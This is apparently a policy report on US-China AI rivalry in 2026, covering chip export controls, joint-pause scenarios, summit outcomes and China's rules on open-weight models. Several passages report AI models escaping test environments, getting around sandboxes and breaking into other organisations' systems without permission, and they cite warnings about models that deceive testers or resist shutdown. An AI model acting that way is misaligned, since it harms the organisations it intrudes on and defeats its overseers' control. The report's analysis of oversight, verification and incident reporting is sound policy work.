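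| China's position before the pause | After pausing alone | After a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | Level | 6 months ahead |
| Level | 6 months behind | Level |
| 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 6 months behind |

Pausing alone would set China back six months whether it was ahead or behind, but the consequences differ. A country that is ahead can give up its lead without being overtaken, and its pause improves safety the most because it stops work on the world's most capable model. A country that is six months behind, which is closest to China's actual position, falls a year behind while its rival continues work on a model that is more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than the one the pausing country gave up.

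A joint pause would freeze the gap between the United States and China, so whether it hurts China depends on how the gap would otherwise have changed. If China would have narrowed the gap by two months during a six-month pause, it ends up two months further behind than it would have been without the pause, but if the gap would have widened by two months, it ends up two months closer.

So Chinese leaders would see a joint pause as locking in defeat only if they expect to catch up. García Herrero's figures on electricity and market share support that expectation, while Epoch AI's figures on chips count against it. A leader who believed the chip forecasts might see a joint pause as a way to keep a small gap from growing. Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, which fits an expectation of catching up, but distrust of Washington would explain the rejection equally well.

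The assumptions leave out two factors, which have opposite effects. The first is that Chinese laboratories can learn from American models. If China paused alone and its laboratories recovered half of the lost ground this way, it would end up nine months behind instead of twelve. A country in the lead has nobody to copy, so in this respect a pause sets the follower back less than it would the leader.

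Chip factories would keep running during a pause in training. On Somala and Bye's figures, in six months Huawei would make the equivalent of roughly 0.4 million H100s and Nvidia more than 9 million. Not all of Nvidia's chips go to American laboratories, but enough do that the American advantage in computing power would probably grow during a joint pause. The stronger the export controls, the more the pause would favour the United States. China would therefore have good reason to insist that any joint pause also cover new data centres or come with looser export controls.

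China was ahead in high-speed rail when it slowed its trains in 2011, but it has never led in frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how it would use a lead there.

### The siege and the self-reliance lobby

Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework lists foreign export controls under supply-chain risks, in a section on the security of computing facilities. It says certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" disrupt the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. The Framework classes this as an "inherent" safety risk of AI, the same category as models that deceive their testers.

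The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If losing access to foreign chips is an *anquan* problem, a new Huawei production line is an *anquan* measure, and its supporters can ask for money on the same grounds as people who want to test models for dangerous behaviour. When an official proposes limiting training in the name of *anquan*, colleagues may use the same word to ask for larger data centres.

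American policy keeps giving these colleagues arguments. When members of Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese companies have also responded with construction plans. DeepSeek wants to build a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The cluster would need about six times as much power as Horinger's AI chips use.

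The controls only partly explain China's push to make its own chips. In 2017, five years before the first of these controls, China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI, and a government with that ambition would have wanted its own chips anyway. The controls made the need more urgent and gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The self-reliance lobby also differs somewhat from a lobby for faster AI. Limits on H200 imports help Huawei but leave Alibaba and Tencent with less computing power, and the leadership largely sided with Huawei. People who want self-reliance might therefore accept some delay in Chinese models if it resulted from Chinese decisions. They would be much more hostile to an agreement that let American officials count China's chips or decide how many it could have.

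### Could Washington trade chips for restraint?

Washington might also be able to trade relief from the controls for Chinese restraint. It could offer China more chips, or the machines to make them, if Beijing agreed to test its most capable models, keep some of their weights closed or limit training.

The history of Nvidia's H200 chip shows that the controls are negotiable. Trump loosened them after a summit, in a deal that brought the United States money. But Beijing made no known promise on AI safety in exchange and then declined most of the chips, so offering more of them would give Washington little leverage. China would want lithography machines much more, because it probably cannot make its own before the 2030s, but selling them would also undo more of the American advantage.

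Timing has made a trade less likely. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the BIS rule on rented chips came as Trump prepared to meet Xi in November 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that congressional Democrats had already pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September summit. If Congress bans Blackwell sales for 18 months, American negotiators will also have less to offer.

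Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt any American promise. Washington stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within three months, and in 2026 it opened H200 sales to China ten months before cutting off Chinese access to rented chips. American negotiators would worry that China could resume training at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had delivered. The two sides could reduce both problems by trading concessions in small steps, such as one batch of chips for each completed round of model testing.

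The current rules do not reward restraint. BIS applies the November rule based on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it uses, so a Chinese laboratory that tests its models carefully and keeps the dangerous ones closed faces the same limit as one that does neither. Washington could change this by making some licences depend on safety practices, though it would need a way to check those practices.

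### Do the controls make AI safer?

The best argument that chip controls help safety is that a country with a lead can slow down without being overtaken, so the controls give the United States time that it could spend on safety. They also reduce the number of laboratories able to build the most dangerous models, and several of the Chinese laboratories they hold back publish their models' weights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends the controls on grounds of American advantage rather than safety, but its main calculation applies to both. If the United States had exported three million H200s to China in 2026, it would have supplied more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. That could have closed most of the gap that makes it possible to consider an American slowdown.

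The Council weakens its case by overstating it. It says that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's output, which is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much as Huawei. The larger problem for the safety argument is that a lead improves safety only if Americans use some of it to take precautions. If they use all of it to move faster, the controls slow Chinese developers without reducing the danger at the frontier.

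Critics can argue that the controls undermine Chinese restraint. When Washington restricts China's access to chips and then asks it to slow down for safety, Chinese officials have an obvious reason to suspect that the request serves the same purpose as the restrictions. The shortage also encourages researchers to find methods that get more out of each chip. Once they know how to train a dangerous model on fewer chips, a limit on the size of data centres protects people less, in China or anywhere else. And a laboratory short of computing power has a strong incentive to use what it has for the next model instead of for safety tests.

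The critics' strongest long-term argument may be that the controls will eventually reduce American leverage. While China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines, the United States and its allies have some influence over how fast Chinese AI advances. A complete Chinese supply chain would end that influence and make it harder for outsiders even to estimate how many chips China has. Beijing already wanted such a supply chain before the controls, but they have given it a reason to accept the cost.

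Both sides can be right, because the controls probably reduce what Chinese laboratories can build over the next few years and also make Beijing less willing to limit itself voluntarily. The first effect is easier to measure and is likely to be larger while Huawei remains four years behind. It would shrink as Chinese factories caught up, but Beijing's distrust could easily last longer than the chip shortage.

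## How Beijing answered the calls for a joint slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, and one of them wanted China to take part. China's foreign ministry responded within two days, and Xi met Trump twice over the following ten weeks. This episode is the closest there has been to a direct test of whether Beijing would slow down, but it was a poor test because the American government opposed a slowdown too.

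### From the May summit to the September essay

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments opened a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Over the summer, American and Chinese AI models broke out of their tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several cases besides the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations, and testers later found Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of their evaluations.

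On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for a slowdown the same weekend.

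The state-run Global Times accused Amodei of Cold War thinking. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he called instead for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

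On the same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which includes warnings about self-improving AI and models that resist shutdown. These were rather similar to the American warnings that another part of the Chinese state was dismissing as fear-mongering. The timing was probably a coincidence, since TC260 launched the document at an annual cybersecurity event.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In the remarks that Xinhua quoted, Guo objected to confrontation, which was an easy criticism to make of Amodei's passages on China. In those remarks, he didn't deny that AI was dangerous or mention the speed of development. Guo's reply therefore rejected Amodei's proposal without settling whether China would ever slow down.

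### What the Washington summit produced

As officials prepared for the leaders' meeting in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026).

On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". The post, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), continued, "That is China's position also." Xi sounded more open to limits, saying the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that the two leaders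 had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI and hold its next meeting by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel. Berkowitz writes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

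The channel might affect whether Beijing acts, even though it doesn't limit any model. Zhang argues that little bad news reaches China's top leaders from below, but an American warning about a Chinese model would go straight to Beijing. The leadership might not believe it, given how its foreign ministry described the last set of American warnings.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They talked for about an hour amid new friction over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The American rule on rented computing power took effect that day.

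China's published account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. American officials described more agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reports. The next day Bessent described an understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his description at some length.

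| Subject | China's published account | American officials |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | The two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI risks and keep AI under human control | Trump: both leaders agreed that some joint guardrails are needed |
| Military AI | No mention | Bessent: humans should always be involved in military decisions, and AI should not act alone in major operations |
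| Global rules | No mention | Trump: the United States opposes global regulation of AI |

Beijing may well accept the principle that humans should stay in charge of military AI, since it would give up little by doing so and the principle matches its own language about human control. But only one side has described the promise, which makes it hard to hold the other side to it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work. Thorbecke called it "the lowest imaginable bar" for US-China cooperation.

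It is unclear whether the AI safety dialogue took place. Thorbecke writes that talks were supposed to be held alongside the Shenzhen meeting, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention them. Neither account reports anyone proposing slower development.

### Beijing's objections

One objection concerned the people calling for the slowdown. Amodei, Altman and Musk run companies that compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Chinese models had just taken a large share of the market for cheap AI. Officials in Beijing already accused Washington of pursuing an AI monopoly, and they could easily see the proposal as a way to protect American sales.

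But the commercial explanation doesn't explain everything. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Altman also scaled back his company's development. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. A company that only wanted to hurt its Chinese competitors would have had little reason to publicise its own failures.

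Beijing's complaint that the proposal would preserve the American lead is much better founded. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". The same article cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, so Xin was objecting to something Amodei had actually proposed.

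If Chinese models are three to eight months behind and keep improving at their present rate, American companies could stop development for three to eight months before Chinese companies caught up. To slow down for longer and keep their lead, they would need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because of chip controls. Amodei wanted both, which meant China would be helping to enforce an arrangement designed partly to keep it behind.

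After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the principles China wanted for its relations with the United States. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that he defined fairness partly as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity as addressing each side's concerns on an equal basis. Wang was speaking about the whole relationship, but a slowdown that preserved an American lead would meet neither definition. American officials have done little to ease suspicion that they want such a lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

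China also prefers to discuss AI rules in other forums, above all the United Nations, where developing countries have a voice. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, its representative, Jia Guide, presented China as a pioneer in helping other countries build their AI capacity. A plan that comes from the head of an American company and needs agreement between two governments leaves developing countries out.

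This is the weakest of Beijing's objections. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, so the Americans did take their warnings to a forum that China accepts. Beijing was also willing to negotiate an incident channel with Washington alone.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organization is meant to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

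China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to a list of that day's votes in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve it, out of a group that by then numbered 38. China says the organization will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South.

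These priorities have little to do with slowing frontier AI. Helping Laos or Pakistan use AI is worthwhile, but it spreads the technology, and quite possibly Chinese models too. A limit on the most powerful models would need the consent of the countries that build them, in practice the United States and China. Trump opposes global regulation, so American membership is unlikely for now.

If Beijing ever decided to accept a limit on training, it could still use the organization to present the limit as a global rule that China had helped write, which would be much easier to defend at home than a concession to Washington. It could also press other members not to host laboratories trying to escape the rule. The aims Xinhua describes include none of this, so for now the organization is better evidence that China wants a leading role in AI governance than that it wants restraint.

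### Was it a refusal?

Beijing's response could have been a refusal in principle, a refusal of these particular terms, or an opening position in a negotiation.

People who think Beijing rejected a slowdown in principle can point out that Xi, in his published remarks in Washington and Shenzhen, called for AI to stay under human control but not for it to develop more slowly. Guo's alternative to the American proposal was more development, open to everyone. Chinese companies also did not act as if they expected a pause. DeepSeek raised its October funding, mainly for computing power, a month after Amodei's essay. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone is weak evidence, because he was defending his own policy and Xi did not confirm it in his remarks that day.

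Lim's view that Beijing wants an equal seat implies that it is refusing the terms instead. Comments by some Chinese experts and executives fit this view. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Associated Press before the Washington summit that it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole safety debate as geopolitical competition. He saw room to cooperate on cyberattacks, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control. According to Thorbecke, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, recently said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep every country safe. Neither speaks for the Politburo, and neither proposed a pause, but both treat the danger as real and shared.

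There is less evidence that Beijing was bargaining. It has leverage, because a long American slowdown would depend on Chinese cooperation, and Wang asked Washington in the same briefing to treat Chinese companies fairly. The obvious demand would be relief from chip controls, but Beijing hasn't publicly linked the two. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant, told the Associated Press before the summit that any loosening of the controls probably wouldn't be up for negotiation. Negotiators often keep their demands private, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out bargaining.

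Beijing's public statements best fit a refusal of the proposed terms rather than of any slowdown, but a government that never intended to slow down and wanted to sound reasonable would say the same things. A government that objected only to the terms would have good reason to suggest better ones, such as equal limits for both countries. Beijing has proposed better communication, an early-warning system and a new international organization, but no slowdown of its own design. The lack of a counter-offer makes a refusal in principle somewhat more likely than it would seem from the official statements alone.

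Beijing may have seen no point in drafting a counter-offer for Trump. He had said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he dismissed the calls for a slowdown. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules for AI. The German Marshall Fund notes that his administration reviews new models before release under a nominally voluntary arrangement, so he isn't against every safeguard. But the call Beijing rejected came from one executive's essay, and no American official offered to slow American companies if China did the same.

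Trump's position also makes Xi's words less informative. Xi could go to the White House and call for human control of AI, confident that Trump wouldn't ask him to delay any Chinese model. If Trump had offered a six-month pause on equal terms, Xi would have had to accept, refuse or name conditions, and outsiders would have learned more from any of these responses than from all the statements of 2026.

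### What a credible offer would need

Only the American government could make an offer that would test Beijing's willingness to slow down, because Amodei can slow down Anthropic but not its competitors. American policy on chip sales has reversed within months, so Beijing would also want to know that the promise would last, and would find an act of Congress more reassuring than a post on social media.

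The limit would have to apply equally to China and the United States. For example, they might agree that for six months no laboratory would start a training run above a certain amount of computing power. A pause in training alone would still favour the United States, so China would probably also ask for limits on new data centres or looser export controls.

Each side would then have to check that the other was complying, which is the hardest part. Satellite estimates are too imprecise for this. If the agreement capped a site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the limit would fall well inside Epoch AI's estimated range for Huawei's Horinger site, so nobody could tell from the estimate whether the site exceeded it.

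Even an exact count of the chips would not show whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. Inspectors might be able to tell from the data traffic between machines. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging results, while a finished model can serve users from many small groups of chips. But this sign is becoming less reliable. In much of today's training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and the attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

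Inspectors would therefore need access to records of what the chips had run, and perhaps to the buildings themselves. American companies would fear the theft of their methods. Chinese officials would have to let foreigners into sites that Beijing considers vital to national security, soon after Washington had spent years trying to limit the number of chips in them. Both governments would also need help from the countries where their companies rent computers.

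Verification would need to give each country a good chance of catching serious cheating early enough to resume its own work before falling far behind. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because the other country would lose little if a Chinese or American laboratory gained two weeks by cheating during a six-month pause. This is a lower standard than proving that nobody in either country is training a forbidden model, but no public part of the September or November talks came close to meeting it.

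The incident channel is a more realistic starting point. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Associated Press that talking about how to report AI emergencies could help the two countries "build technical confidence over time". They could start by agreeing to report any model's escape from a test environment within, say, 72 hours. Each government could then check the other's reports against outside testers' findings. British testers caught Kimi K3 getting around its sandbox in August, so Washington would have known if Beijing had left that incident out. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on such rules in mid-December, when both plan to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

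## Whether Beijing would restrict open-weight models

If Washington warned Beijing about a dangerous Chinese model after the developer had published its weights, Chinese officials could punish the company but could not retrieve the copies. They would have to act before publication to keep the weights from spreading. So far they have let companies publish some of China's strongest models, and the export controls they proposed in October 2026 would mostly let this continue. A ban on publishing weights would not limit how capable a model companies could train. Officials have discussed limits on open models with developers, but there is no known sign of similar talks about a cap on training.

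### Why companies give their models away

Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024. After DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Z.ai's leaders decided that they could win attention by publishing weights and earn money from paid access afterwards. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, also said that a Chinese firm had to be open to get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). An API is an online connection to a model on the developer's servers. Customers who download the weights can keep their data on their own machines.

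Scarce computing power is another reason to publish weights. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as America. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, high demand forced it to stop accepting new subscribers within days, Scientific American reports. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run K3 for those customers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Moonshot and later Alibaba sought a share of the revenue from companies that host their models, so a free download can still bring in money.

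Publishing a model's weights also gets a company free engineering work from outsiders. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Alibaba can learn from any of them. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their software to a model when they have its weights, which makes it easier for users to run the model without Nvidia chips.

The government also benefits from foreign use of Chinese open models. Downloads of these models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead global AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. The law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

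Cheung and Wang also stress sovereignty. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason for the state to want the weights but a weaker reason to publish them, since DeepSeek could give a model to the army without posting it on the internet.

### Why safety experts worry

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours releasing advanced models in tiers, warns that others can retrain a published model to get around its safeguards. The developer also cannot see how others use the model on their own machines.

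Some Chinese open models are released with weak safeguards. According to Just Security, American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by a few months on capability but by much more on safety. When British and American officials tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

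A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

That is a fair point about hostile governments, but it is less convincing about criminals. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, would take up about 1.4 terabytes. They would fit in the memory of roughly 20 Nvidia H100 chips, which a criminal group could rent. That would be too few chips to serve a large public, but enough for a group looking for a flaw in one bank's software.

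Chinese experts have raised the same problem. At a May 2026 roundtable on open-source AI held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody could trace modified copies. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would file basic open technology with a regulator, put frontier technology through export controls and a security assessment, and in principle keep the technology most important to national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

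These are proposals by academics, and TC260's voluntary Framework doesn't give regulators the power to stop a company from publishing weights either.

### The July meetings

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had held meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, attended by officials from the economic planning agency, the NDRC. They discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. One source told Reuters that officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. According to the report, which the Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether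 or when they would take effect.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the options go as far as a ban on public release. In the Reuters story, however, that option comes from the legal experts' roundtable, which Reuters offered as a hint of what the ministry might do. So it is uncertain whether officials themselves threatened to close any models.

The main motive in July seems to have been protecting secrets. Punishing theft and screening investors would help keep valuable technology and companies in Chinese hands, which Beijing had been trying to do all year. In April it had ordered the American company Meta to give up its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Neither measure would do much to stop a hacker from misusing a published model.

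Two of the sources also said that officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. In June the American government had barred foreigners from Mythos and a related model. The worry and the ban would both encourage Beijing to treat its own best models as strategic assets, but fear of Mythos is mainly a reason to build a Chinese equivalent.

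Later events make it unlikely that the ministry had decided to end open releases. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had replaced an Anthropic model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Xi then praised open source at the Shanghai conference, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a day earlier than planned.

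Webster cautions against treating Xi's speech as a final decision, because Xi also called for security and controllability, and "open source and openness" was already a stock phrase in the 2017 AI plan. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security. Still, officials did not stop Moonshot from uploading K3's weights, though they had eleven days after the model's launch to do so.

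### The October proposal

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The notice lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

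A large model would fall under the restrictions if it met any of three conditions, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists them:

- Its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, would need roughly five weeks for this if its chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed.
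- It has more than 2 trillion parameters. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, notes that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that line.
- Its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

Models trained on what the state classes as "important data" would also face restrictions, whatever their size. The ministries want a complete ban for a few technologies, including models trained on even more sensitive "core data", agents built mainly for defence or core government work, and technology that uses AI to generate malicious code.

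"Restricted" sounds severe, but the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for several kinds of export, including open-sourcing AI technology. In most such cases a company could export as soon as it had applied. The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it reached foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
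| New publication of weights | Automatic licence |
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Model installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Model installed on other servers abroad | Licence needed, with no general promise of automatic approval |

Under the export controls, a company could publish a restricted model openly worldwide more easily than it could install the same model for one customer in Jakarta. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions the favourable treatment of past and future open releases in its opening summary, and Concordia AI wrote in its October brief that the controls were not the end of open weights.

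Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology to foreigners or come under foreign control. They must give details of the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the announcement did not open a new market for them. It mostly reassured users that the flow of models would continue. But in its notice the ministry asks companies only to register, while Yuyuan Tantian described the result as a right that the companies had obtained. If officials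 also see registration that way, they may feel free to withhold it.

### Secrets, misuse or bargaining

The October proposal served several purposes. The spokesperson stressed misuse, warning that AI-written malicious code could help attackers hit critical infrastructure and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups or other malicious actors. The spokesperson said the aim was to keep AI under human control. The ban on such technology and the restrictions on AI tools that search for software flaws fit that explanation well.

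Most of the other AI items that have become public seem meant more to protect secrets. Chip designs, fast connections for computing clusters and models trained on state data are valuable to a competitor whether or not they are dangerous to the public. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who call the revision a routine way to prevent the outflow of core technologies. The registration rule also covers a change to foreign ownership, so it would have applied to a deal like the sale of Manus.

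The best explanation for the generous treatment of open weights is that Beijing wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models and accepted some risk in exchange. If it cared only about protecting secrets, it would not readily allow developers to publish finished models, even though they can still keep their training methods and data private. Published weights would also worry it more than any other form of export if it cared only about preventing misuse. The spokesperson said that the ministries had listened to the main companies before drafting the list. Those companies had good reasons to ask for this exception.

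There is also some evidence of bargaining. The ministries published the draft three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, and the comment period ended four days before Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen. The spokesperson promised easier terms for members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives other governments a reason to join. But the spokesperson denied that the measures targeted any country, and China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention them. The controls may be more useful to Beijing as a threat for later. Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

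### Could the licences become a safety gate?

Unlike China's filing system for chatbots, the controls would be triggered partly by how capable a model is. A developer would have to apply for permission before publishing a very strong model, even if it offered no public chatbot. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the danger of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is just before a developer uploads the weights.

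As drafted, though, the procedure would let almost everything through. Companies have to register mainly commercial information, which does not include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Questions about the recipient and destination make little sense for a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished registering within six days of the announcement, which is too fast for a serious examination unless officials had started one earlier.

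The thresholds also suit secrecy better than safety. A model that ranks in the top ten today may drop out within months because competitors have released better ones, and the ministries promise to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. This makes sense for protecting commercial secrets, which lose value as they age. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after ten others surpass it.

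The ministries could fix much of this without a new law. They could keep automatic licences for most models, require outside tests for any that meet the thresholds, and refuse a licence to any model that could substantially help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. They would need testers from outside the commerce ministry, whose officials normally deal with trade.

Officials may also already be able to block almost any strong coding model by broadly interpreting the ban on technology for generating malicious code. They probably have specialised tools in mind, but the spokesperson did not explain whether the ban covers a general model that writes such code well.

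Even a strict version would only be a gate for exports and would not stop a company from using the model at home.

### What the companies chose for themselves

Some developers have become more careful without any published order. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, with security reviews before it opened the weights. Concordia AI reported this on 10 September, about two months after the news that Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's meetings and five weeks before the export proposal.

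The timing suggests that the meetings may have influenced Z.ai. Its managers had heard officials discuss limits on open models, and a visible review was an easy way to show that they could be trusted to keep releasing them. But critics had also pointed out GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, so the company had reason to conduct a review even without official pressure. If regulators did ask for the review, they apparently left its design to Z.ai.

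Moonshot's case is harder to interpret. In October it curbed Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks, the same month the ministries proposed to ban or restrict two kinds of AI hacking technology. The ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal. It also had reason to respond to the embarrassing British and American test of K3. But if the curbs left the model's hacking skills in place, as K3.1 Pro's high cyber scores suggest, anyone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

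Alibaba's decisions look mostly commercial. It offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Chinese media had described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who were more interested in API revenue. Webster thinks business is the most likely explanation, because Alibaba is a large cloud provider and needs customers for its servers. By mid-August it had returned to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba had been at the ministry's meetings, so it probably would not have released those weights if officials there had demanded that companies keep their models closed.

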